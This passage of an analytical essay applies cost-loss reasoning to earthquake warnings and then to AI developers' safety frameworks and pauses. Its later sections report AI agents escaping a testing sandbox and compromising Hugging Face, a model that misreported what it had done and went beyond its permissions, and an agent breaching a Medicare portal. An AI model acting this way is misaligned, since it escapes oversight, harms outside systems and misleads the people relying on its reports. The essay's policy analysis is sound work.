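Here λ is the number of earthquakes per year, ν the share that come without an alarm, and τ the share of time spent under alarm. The loss is α for a missed earthquake, γ for a predicted one, and β for a year of continuous alarm. With no alarms, the yearly loss would be αλ, so the policy is worthwhile if (α − γ)λ(1 − ν) is greater than βτ. This means the harm avoided in predicted earthquakes must exceed the loss from all the alarms.

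The paper adds that natural scientists could hardly accept a measure of forecast quality that depends on a ruling party's priorities or the latest election. This is a good reason to have seismologists estimate p and to leave C and A to officials and voters, since these values depend on what a society can afford and how much it values safety.

A forecast can be better than chance and still not be worth acting on. *Statistical tests for evaluating an earthquake prediction method* (2018) argues that, with realistic costs for false alarms, many prediction schemes will prove "economically useless, but statistically significant".

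### What a false alarm costs

So far a false alarm has cost only the $300 spent on leaving. It may also make people less likely to obey the next warning. Call this extra cost F. It arises only when no earthquake comes, which has probability 1 − p, so leaving is now worthwhile when

pA > C + (1 − p)F, or p > (C + F)/(A + F)

If F is $100, the threshold is $400 divided by $40,100, or about 1 percent. The acceptable number of false alarms per hit falls from about 132 to 99.

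Valuing the trust lost to a false alarm at $100 per person is fairly pessimistic. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a real earthquake will follow a later warning while people still remember the false alarm. If the memory makes them 25 percentage points less likely to leave, the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.25 × $40,000, or $100. If it makes them only 5 points less likely to leave, F is $20 and the threshold hardly changes.

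Tornado warnings provide some of the best evidence on the size of this effect, because the United States issues so many. About three-quarters of them have been false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes from 1986 onwards killed and injured more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths.

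That is a large effect, but earlier research had found little evidence of one, and later surveys in the south-eastern United States did not find it either. Residents had a poor idea of how often their local warnings were false, and the true rate did not predict whether they said they took shelter. Deaths are probably better evidence than survey answers. However, places with many false alarms may also have tornadoes that are harder to detect or survive, and the statistical controls may not have fully accounted for this.

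American forecasters have since moved towards fewer false alarms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that they adopted "a higher threshold for warning", and so missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons thought the change had merit because of the casualty results.

Even a short warning is expensive if it covers enough people. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, time worth $2.7 billion a year, or about $11.50 an hour. Those warnings covered whole counties. Forecasters can reduce the cost by warning only the area in a storm's path, even if they get no better at predicting tornadoes.

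It's unclear how far these results apply to earthquakes. The false alarm in Liaoning in the winter of 1974–75 may have led some people to stay indoors that February, but nobody has measured the effect. Evacuating for an earthquake is also much more demanding than spending an hour in a basement, and at a 1 percent threshold nearly every alarm would be false. But a town may go decades between such alarms.

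### L'Aquila, 2009

On 6 April 2009 an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 struck L'Aquila in central Italy and killed 309 people. Small earthquakes had shaken the area for three months, including one of magnitude 4.3 a week before and one of magnitude 4 a few hours before. In 2012 a court convicted six scientists and a civil protection official of manslaughter over reassurances given to the public shortly before the earthquake. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014. Such prosecutions give advisers a personal reason to prefer false alarms, regardless of the harm to everyone else.

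van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010), in *When are mitigation actions warranted*, asked whether an evacuation would have been justified on the evidence available before the earthquake. They combined the changing probability of strong shaking with estimates of how many people would die, and compared the expected loss with the cost of evacuating. They concluded that evacuation "is rarely cost-effective" and that future measures should target the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil. The small earthquakes had clearly raised the danger, but not to a level that justified moving people out.

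Stefan Wiemer, one of the three, later took part in a study that reached a different answer. *Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b values* (Gulia, Tormann and colleagues, 2016) compared several ways of estimating the chance, just before the real earthquake, that one of magnitude 6.3 or more would strike within a day.

| Method | Estimated chance within a day |
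|---|---|
| Long-term average | 0.002% |
| Two versions of the standard model of earthquakes triggering others | 0.005% and 0.01% |
| Recent rate of small earthquakes | 0.01% |
| Recent rate and recent b-value | 0.45% |

The b-value had fallen from 1.0 to 0.66, which means that earthquakes were only about 4.6 times rarer with each step up in magnitude, instead of ten times rarer. The smallest shocks used in the analysis were magnitude 1.3, and over the five steps from there to magnitude 6.3 the difference multiplies to about fifty. This accounts for nearly all of the gap between the last two rows. The high estimate therefore depends on extending a pattern in tiny earthquakes to a magnitude far larger than any of them.

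Gulia and colleagues then valued a life at $1 million and considered evacuation costs of $20, $50 and $500 per person per day. At $50, evacuating is worthwhile if a person's risk of death that day is above one in 20,000. If the chance of the earthquake is 0.01 percent, only residents with more than a 50 percent chance of dying in it exceed that level. If the chance is 0.45 percent, a risk of about 1 percent is enough. By their estimate, the risk to people in the weakest houses, with walls of dry stone, clay or mud, passed the $50 threshold three days before the earthquake. Even at its peak, the chance of such an earthquake that day was below 1 percent.

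This is not enough to show that L'Aquila should have been evacuated. The team knew which swarm had ended in disaster, and in quiet years natural variation in the b-value had raised and lowered their estimate by about a factor of ten. They write that the method needs testing on many past sequences, including ones with no large earthquake, before anyone considers using it. Until then, nobody knows how many Italian towns would have been evacuated unnecessarily.

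The advice to target weak buildings is more reliable because it doesn't depend on which forecast is right. With the earlier figures, someone in an old stone house who has a 5 percent chance of dying if an earthquake strikes should leave when the probability of an earthquake reaches 0.15 percent. A neighbour in a sound building, with a 0.1 percent chance of dying, should stay until it reaches 7.5 percent. At most probabilities between those two thresholds, a single order for the whole town would be wrong for one of them.

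### Cheap measures and staged response

Hurricane forecasts can justify large evacuations because the storm is quite likely to arrive. Earthquake forecasts rarely give such a high probability. Douglas and Azarbakht report that the danger can rise a thousandfold before a large earthquake, yet the chance of damaging shaking in the following days or weeks generally remains below 5 percent. In *Decision support system for community earthquake drills* (2022), the same two researchers write that the chance of a severe earthquake is often less than 1 percent a day, even when the danger is unusually high. So the measures worth taking are mostly those that cost very little compared with the harm they prevent.

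In the paper's examples, taking down a shop sign might cost $20 and avoid an expected $10,000 of harm if strong shaking comes, so it is worthwhile once the probability of strong shaking reaches 0.2 percent. Moving a valuable sculpture to safety for $50 could avoid $50,000 of damage, which gives a threshold of 0.1 percent. Clearing 100 boxes from high shelves costs $200 and protects goods worth $10,000. The paper gives a loss-to-cost ratio of 20 for the boxes, but its own figures give a ratio of 50 and a threshold of 2 percent.

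A cheap measure is worth taking early only if it also prevents enough harm. The next table compares three measures for the same household, in which each person has a 1 percent chance of dying if the earthquake comes. The last row repeats the figures for the earlier evacuation, and the other figures are again invented.

| Measure for three days | Cost per person | Risk of death removed | Threshold compared with doing nothing | Threshold compared with the row above |
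|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move beds away from heavy furniture | $5 | 10% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Sleep outside but go to work as usual | $40 | 50% | 0.16% | 0.18% |
| Leave the district completely | $300 | 80% | 0.75% | 1.7% |

The last column applies when all three measures are available. Leaving the district costs $260 more than sleeping outside and removes only another 30 percentage points of risk, worth $15,000, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of an earthquake is above 1.7 percent. That is more than twice the threshold when the only alternative to leaving is doing nothing. At 0.5 percent, the household should sleep outside and go to work in the morning. Qinglong's leaders chose a similar approach in July 1976.

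Examining a warning sign more closely can be a valuable first step. Suppose officials can only evacuate or do nothing, and the chance of an earthquake is 0.5 percent, so they do nothing. Now suppose extra instruments could identify the tenth of such swarms that are dangerous, with a 5 percent chance of an earthquake, and show that the rest are harmless. Evacuating only for the dangerous tenth would bring an average net benefit of 0.1 × (0.05 × $40,000 − $300), or $170 per person for each swarm. Officials should be willing to pay up to that amount for the instruments, even though most readings would lead to no action.

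Some measures are justified at such a low probability of disaster that they do not need a warning. Douglas and Azarbakht point out that people should permanently take any action that is worthwhile at the ordinary level of danger. Kelin Wang, who led the Haicheng reconstruction, and Garry Rogers went further in 2014, arguing that preparedness should not fluctuate from day to day or week to week. That is good advice for measures like fixing shelves to walls, but not for sleeping outdoors, which a town cannot do all year.

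### Japan's advisories

Japan has a staged response plan for the Nankai Trough, a plate boundary off its Pacific coast. A very large earthquake and tsunami there could kill hundreds of thousands of people, according to a Reuters report carried by China Daily (2024). The government introduced the present system in 2017. Science News' *Why Japan issued its first-ever mega-earthquake alert* explains that the system starts when an earthquake of magnitude 6.8 or more strikes along or near the trough. The Japan Meteorological Agency announces an investigation, consults an expert panel, and then issues one of three bulletins. Osaka City tells residents to expect that bulletin no sooner than two hours after the earthquake.

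| Bulletin | Main trigger | Chance of a very large earthquake within a week | What residents should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megathrust Earthquake Alert | Magnitude 8.0 or more on the plate boundary | About 7% | Leave for a week if they could not escape a tsunami in time |
| Megathrust Earthquake Attention | Magnitude 7.0 or more | About 0.4% | Check supplies and escape routes, and otherwise live normally |
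| End of Investigation | Neither | Not notably raised | Nothing beyond ordinary preparation |

The two percentages come from worldwide records since 1904. Seven of 103 earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more were followed within a week by another of similar size nearby, while six of 1,437 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more were followed by one of about magnitude 8 or above. Both rates are rough because they rest on so few cases. Even so, the example's 0.75 percent threshold for evacuation lies comfortably between them, which fits Japan's decision to ask some people to evacuate after the larger shock but not after the smaller one. Japan's Cabinet Office also lists an unusual slow slip of the plates as a reason for the lower bulletin, but the 0.4 percent does not apply to that case.

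Japan first issued the lower bulletin on 8 August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off Miyazaki in the south-west. The official chance of a very large Nankai earthquake was then 70 to 80 percent over thirty years, or roughly 0.1 percent in an ordinary week. The Miyazaki earthquake had therefore made a very large Nankai earthquake about four or five times more likely, which is a weak signal by the standards of the previous section. Temblor's *Japan’s magnitude 7.1 shock triggers megaquake warning. How likely is this scenario?* shows that the site lay at the end of a danger zone that the government had extended to Miyazaki only after the 2011 disaster. The advisory ended on 15 August without a larger earthquake.

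Officials had asked people to carry on with their lives, but many did not. Tourists cancelled hotel bookings at the peak of the summer holidays. Some towns closed their beaches, a railway company slowed its high-speed trains, and the prime minister cancelled a trip to Central Asia.

We can roughly estimate how much disruption the advisory could justify. Suppose the earthquake would kill 200,000 people and the advisory would prevent 5 percent of those deaths. At $5 million per life, those 10,000 lives are worth $50 billion, so a 0.4 percent chance of saving them is worth $200 million. A week of cancelled holidays along hundreds of kilometres of coast could cost more than that, although some tourists would spend their money elsewhere or later. Checking supplies costs so little that it is easily justified, but closing a beach for a week is harder to justify unless people there would have had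 no time to escape.

The normal danger is itself uncertain. By July 2026 the government was giving the thirty-year chance as 60 to 90 percent or higher, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tsunami from Japan megaquake could destroy 2 million cars* (2026). If the risk is spread evenly over time, that range implies a chance of about one in 1,700 to one in 700 in an ordinary week.

Japan has a separate advisory for its northern coast because, in 2011, a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck there two days before the magnitude 9 one. Japan first issued the advisory after the Aomori earthquake of December 2025, and issued it again on 20 April 2026 after a magnitude 7.7 earthquake. No larger earthquake came while either advisory was in force.

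Rikuzentakata, a city on that coast, surveyed its residents after both. *認知度は58％まで向上 北海道・三陸沖後発地震注意情報 市がアンケート結果公表* (菅野, 2026), a local newspaper article, reports the results. The share who had already heard of the advisory rose from 39 percent to 57.5 percent, and 90 percent of those answering the second survey wanted to keep it. A third had checked their emergency supplies and 30 percent had checked their escape routes, but 31 percent had done nothing. Six people used the voluntary shelter the city opened, although 83 percent thought it was necessary.

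Two false alarms left the public better informed and mostly supportive, which suggests that F was small or even negative. The survey is only moderate evidence, because fewer than half of those contacted replied, and those who did were probably more interested in earthquakes than most. The head of the city's disaster office expects people to get used to the advisories. He is watching whether they make a habit of checking their preparations or come to assume that doing nothing is safe.

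Mistakes are more acceptable in Japan's early-warning system, which sends alerts after an earthquake has started, because people usually only have to take cover for a minute or so. On 16 October 2026 it issued an alert from Hokkaido to central Japan after overestimating an earthquake's magnitude at 9.9, as the Japan Meteorological Agency acknowledged the same day in *令和８年10月16日12時40分に発表した緊急地震速報（警報）について* (2026). At the tornado study's $11.50 an hour, a minute costs about 20 cents per person, so any loss of trust probably mattered more than the lost time.

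### Objections to pricing lives

Many people find it offensive to compare a life with $5 million. The usual reply is that people still set a price when they refuse to name one. A public hospital sets a limit when it turns down a very expensive drug. In the evacuation example, an official who keeps everyone at home when the chance of an earthquake is 1 percent implicitly values a life at less than $3.75 million. Writing the figure down at least lets others challenge it.

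A government must still decide what money value to put on a life. Economists often base this figure on what people would pay to reduce their own risk, and poorer people can pay less. A government that used a separate figure for each district would therefore protect rich districts sooner than poor ones with identical houses. Using one figure for everyone removes that problem, but leaving would still be harder for some people than others. During a three-day evacuation, a labourer paid by the day loses three days' food money, while an office worker may lose nothing. If the government pays evacuees for lost wages, both can leave.

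The dollar value placed on a life can matter less than the choice of forecasting method. Valuing a life at $1 million instead of $5 million raises the example's threshold from 0.75 to 3.75 percent, a factor of five. Two methods that used the same earthquakes produced forecasts for L'Aquila that differed by a factor of 45.

### Objections to using averages for rare catastrophes

An average is most convincing when there are many trials, but a town may have a great earthquake once in a thousand years. An official who orders ten evacuations, each when the chance of an earthquake is exactly 0.75 percent, has a 93 percent chance of never seeing an earthquake follow one. The residents will reasonably suspect that the official is useless. A national government is better placed to use the rule, because it makes the same decision for many towns and can expect earthquakes to follow some of the alarms.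 It can also set the threshold in advance, so a local official doesn't have to defend each false alarm alone.

Another objection is that destroying a city is worse than the same number of separate deaths, because the schools, hospitals and families that would help survivors are lost too. We can include this in the rule by increasing A. If leaving would also prevent wider harm as large as the value of the lives saved, the avoidable loss doubles and the threshold falls to about 0.4 percent.

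This adjustment has no obvious limit. If the avoidable loss is large enough, the threshold falls so low that any rumour justifies any expense. The same problem arises for AI when people count human extinction among the possible losses. At a threshold of one in a billion, the decision depends less on the signal than on the chance that the forecasting method is wrong. Many other rumours will have equally tiny probabilities, and nobody can act on all of them. It seems better to reserve expensive measures for probabilities supported by a record of similar cases, and to spend a little on investigating the rest.

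But experts often disagree about the probability. Guagenti and Petrini, in *Probability does not exist*, argue that when there are competing models, analysts should pay more attention to whether each model is believable than to validating its results. One could instead average the forecasts. Giving equal weight to 0.01 and 0.45 percent for L'Aquila yields 0.23 percent, almost all of it from the higher figure. A single alarming model can therefore determine the decision even if most experts doubt it. Weighting each model by its past performance would help, if the record includes swarms that no large earthquake followed.

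## What have AI developers promised to do about warning signs, and what have they done?

To apply the cost-loss rule, a developer must first state how much risk it will accept, and few frontier safety frameworks do so. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining its risk tolerance. Many frameworks used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them. The frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds instead.

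### What counts as a sign, and who decides

The table compares the policies of four developers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. Google DeepMind's framework was revised in September 2025, and the policy of Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, dates from 2024.

| Developer | What counts as a warning sign | Who judges it | What must follow |
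|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Evidence that a model could greatly help to make chemical or biological weapons, commit serious sabotage, or automate AI research | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Safeguards and a published risk analysis; delay only in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI | Evidence that a model is at a "High" or "Critical" level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, a halt to development until adequate safeguards are specified |
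| Google DeepMind | An early-warning test result suggesting that a model may have reached a "critical capability level" | Internal governance bodies | No general release until they accept a written case that the risk is acceptable |
| Magic | A score above 50 percent on a public test of coding skill | Engineers, who must tell the company's leaders and board | A halt to development if tests for dangerous abilities are not ready |

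Magic's trigger is the most explicit. Anyone can run the test, and the policy ties a halt to a score of 50 percent. But the test measures ordinary programming, which is at best a rough guide to danger. Leading models from other companies have since passed 50 percent easily, so the same rule would have triggered a halt at all of those companies, whether or not their models were dangerous.

Anthropic now relies more on judgement and uses fewer fixed tests. Its staff used to run tests named in advance, but since October 2024 they have had to argue that a model is far enough from a threshold. Anthropic explained that the fixed tests may miss new risks or be more cautious than necessary. In its current policy, the company says it cannot yet describe in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. This is probably an honest account of the science, but it makes the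 policy hard to check. Shi and his co-authors could score China's annual earthquake forecasts only because the seismologists had marked the areas on a map beforehand.

SaferAI found the same problem in most frameworks, particularly for expensive steps such as pausing. Companies wrote that they "may consider" a pause or would act "as appropriate", and they often did not make clear who would make the final decision or who could veto it. The median overall score was 18 percent. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54 percent, so a large part of the weakness is not due to immature science.

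Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors. In its February 2025 framework, for example, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. Under that wording, a model could become acceptable just because a rival had released a similar one.

SaferAI scored companies on what they had written, and their practices may be better or worse. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, but rewrote its policy two months later.

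### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, contained a nearly unconditional pause clause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

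Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. Anthropic mainly argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

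The argument fits the cost-loss rule. If there is an even chance that a rival's model would cause the same harm anyway, pausing avoids only half as much loss for the same cost, so the threshold for pausing doubles. But if every developer reasons this way about the others, each may continue at a level of risk where all would prefer a general pause.

Critics objected mainly to the broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous among the abandoned commitments. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic had clearly presented the earlier policy as unconditional and that its employees had never described it as depending on other companies. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, has replied that making such specific commitments was a mistake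 and that ambitious goals work better. He may be right about what a company can usefully plan, but outsiders valued the pause clause because it was supposed to bind Anthropic when pausing had become inconvenient.

GovAI, an AI governance research centre, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. The company also promised regular risk reports assessing the overall danger from its models, and a public list of safety goals. In April it clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and under its current policy it would "strongly consider" doing so.

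Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, delaying as needed until it can or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It must then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

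This does not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In such a race, Anthropic is free to continue, though the danger may be greatest then. If it justifies continuing by citing the risks other companies' models already pose, its chief executive, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must all approve the risk report. The board and the Trust can refuse, but the policy does not specify when they should.

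### A threshold that keeps changing

The threshold for automated AI research has been especially hard to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version of this threshold then in force, but that ruling out a crossing with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than the previous one.

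Two weeks later the new policy replaced the old threshold. A rewrite of that size presumably took longer than that, so the February difficulty probably didn't cause it. Anthropic clarified the new definition in April and revised it again in July.

Under the July version, a model crosses the line if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The line is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, the doubling is plausibly due in large part to automated research, and further acceleration seems likely. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one, so if AI systems normally become 9 times more powerful in a year, by a measure combining computing power and better methods, they would have to become about 81 times (9 × 9) more powerful in that time.

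In the July revision, Anthropic decided that AI tools could greatly speed up research without crossing the threshold if other sources of progress ran out and the overall pace stayed the same. Its reason was that the trend might well continue without accelerating. That is sensible if the aim is to detect a runaway acceleration, but it also means that a company could come to depend on AI for most of its research progress without reaching the threshold, as long as its models could not yet replace the whole staff.

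### OpenAI's changing framework

OpenAI's framework still contains a pause clause for models at the Critical level, but the company has qualified it. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that the April 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly. Even so, both companies' promises to hold back now depend partly on what their rivals do.

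The same revision removed persuasion from the risks that the framework tracks. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi found this argument unconvincing. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the watchdog blog ailabwatch said the new version was clearly better overall, partly because it covered misaligned models used inside the company. But the blog objected that the document was not much of a commitment, because OpenAI did not specify how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

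In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. Ideally these would be "safety cases", full arguments from evidence like those for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said that it was working on a framework for it. If adopted, the requirement would reverse the usual burden of proof, since training would stop unless someone had shown that it was safe enough to continue.

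### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, and SaferAI notes that the fine for a violation can reach $1 million. The law does not specify a level of danger at which a company must stop. If a company removes a pause clause from its framework, the law no longer holds it to that clause, though the company must publish the change and its reasons. Two weeks without training probably costs a frontier developer far more than $1 million, so the fine alone would rarely make it pause.

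Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days, to the California emergency office that issued the earthquake advisories of 1988 and 1989. Most of the listed incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The list also includes a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the danger of catastrophe has materially increased.

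The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Signatories must send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and promise to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is a commitment to pause if they don't, although each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines and, if necessary, have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market.

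Legal duties have already changed one company's list of risks. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). The framework has risk levels for cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion risk that OpenAI had dropped a year earlier.

### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

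In the first prominent test of these promises, Anthropic strengthened its safeguards and did not pause. When it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for the first time. Anthropic's tests had suggested that the model might give real help to someone with basic technical training who wanted to make a biological weapon. In one trial, people wrote plans for obtaining such a weapon, and those with access to the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet.

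The result was ambiguous because the trial was small and a better plan on paper doesn't show that someone could build a weapon. Anthropic wrote that it had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. Its policy left the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

The safeguards included stronger protection against theft of the model and filters to block dangerous requests about weapons. These measures used some extra computing power and blocked some harmless questions from biologists, but Anthropic could still release the model. This was a staged response with a low threshold for action, much like that of Qinglong's farmers, who slept in tents but kept working.

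Eight days earlier, Anthropic had made one part of the standard easier to meet. Version 2.2 of its policy, dated 14 May, no longer required ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as employees determined to steal the model. The company argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that few employees were capable of such a theft. The argument is plausible, but changing a standard the week before having to meet it is bound to look convenient.

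Anthropic has kept the safeguards for later models, and its current policy promises to maintain or improve them. Once built, a filter is fairly cheap to keep running, whereas an earthquake evacuation gets harder to sustain every day.

### The pause of August 2026

OpenAI's clearest pause on a warning sign came in August 2026. In July, the company's models had escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them during testing, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the July incident.

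The Critical threshold is high. One way for a model to meet it is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI had only preliminary test results and experts' opinions. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) soon used firmer wording than OpenAI had, reporting that the company had "determined" that Astra presented a Critical risk. Stopping whenever a company cannot rule out a danger is a much more sensitive rule than stopping only when it has confirmed the danger. But nobody can say how sensitive without a probability, because "cannot rule out" could mean a 2 percent chance or a 50 percent one.

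OpenAI reached its conclusion on the evening of 6 August and published it the next day. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and set up monitoring of all uses of the model as an agent that carries out tasks by itself. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. By 18 August that training had resumed, but the largest planned run and a significant share of the research involving Astra and cybersecurity were still on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

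Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company's plan to do smaller-scale training and evaluations before that largest run, to check the safeguards and gather more evidence that the model would behave as intended. OpenAI was therefore using the delay to learn more about the warning sign, while the evacuees at Haicheng could not learn more about theirs by waiting outside.

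The new monitoring added about 20 percent to computing costs, according to an estimate reported in Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The pause took up two weeks of training time and threatened to delay Astra's release. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily" informed the government of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

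OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, but its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, names the incident and the Astra results as the two developments that had underscored the growing risks. It is hard to tell whether the test results would have led to the same pause without a real breach a few weeks earlier. At Haicheng, too, officials had received forecasts for months but ordered people outdoors only after a shock that everybody could feel.

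Fortune described this as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was actually stopping. Anthropic told Axios that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Reuters reported this after the Wall Street Journal did (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, CNA, 2026). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn’t quite meet the bar" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

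Jain said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. In the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) called the decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons.

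OpenAI's framework does not set High and Critical levels for these faults. Its thresholds mainly concern what a model could do, whereas the company acted on tests of how the model behaved. It is encouraging that OpenAI responded to a warning sign its framework did not list, but the published thresholds would not have helped an outsider predict the decision.

Both faults have ordinary explanations. A model trained to finish long tasks may learn not to stop and ask, and it may falsely report success because it is mistaken about what it has done. But an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions could do real damage whatever the cause. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold back such a product, since businesses don't want an agent they can't rely on. The decision is therefore weaker evidence that the company would sacrifice profit than it first appears.

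The direct loss was the October launch. OpenAI said it would work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited only a few weeks longer for a new model. We can't tell from the release date alone whether engineers quickly corrected the faults, the next model never had them, or the company judged that model more leniently.

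OpenAI has said that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, sets out separate controls for research, internal use and public release. This separation matters for GPT-6.1 Astra because withholding a model only protects the public from dangers that arise after release. The Hugging Face incident happened earlier, during testing.

### Why a quiet month after a pause proves little

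If no harm follows an AI pause, it is hard to tell whether the pause prevented it or there was never any danger. Earthquake evacuations rarely raise this problem, because they do not affect whether the fault slips. After an AI pause, engineers may have repaired the model, added safeguards or abandoned the model, so nobody sees what would have happened without the pause.

Let q be the probability, at the time of the warning, that continuing would have caused serious harm. Let e be the probability that the pause prevents that harm if the danger is real. If no harm follows, the probability that the danger was real is

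qe ÷ (qe + 1 − q)

The better a pause works, the less its aftermath shows about whether it was needed. Suppose q is 10 percent. If the pause has no effect on the danger, as with earthquakes, e is 0 and the formula gives 0, so the absence of harm shows that the alarm was false. If the pause works nine times out of ten, the result is 0.09 ÷ 0.99, or about 9.1 percent. If it always works, the result is 10 percent, the same as before the pause.

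OpenAI's supporters can therefore count the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra as a hit, and its competitors can call it a false alarm, with neither at risk of being proved wrong. The results are more informative when a company ignores a warning sign. If it releases a worrying model to millions of people and no harm follows for a year, the danger was probably smaller than it looked. But deliberately collecting such evidence would be reckless when the possible harm is a catastrophe.

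When a developer withholds a model, evidence about the danger has to come from somewhere other than its release. Staff can study the model in a secure setting or try to reproduce the behaviour in smaller models. They can also examine incidents in which developers had not paused and a model misbehaved.

### OpenAI's published incidents

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most from May or June, according to Fortune's October article *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In June, for example, one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, Information Age reported in November. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

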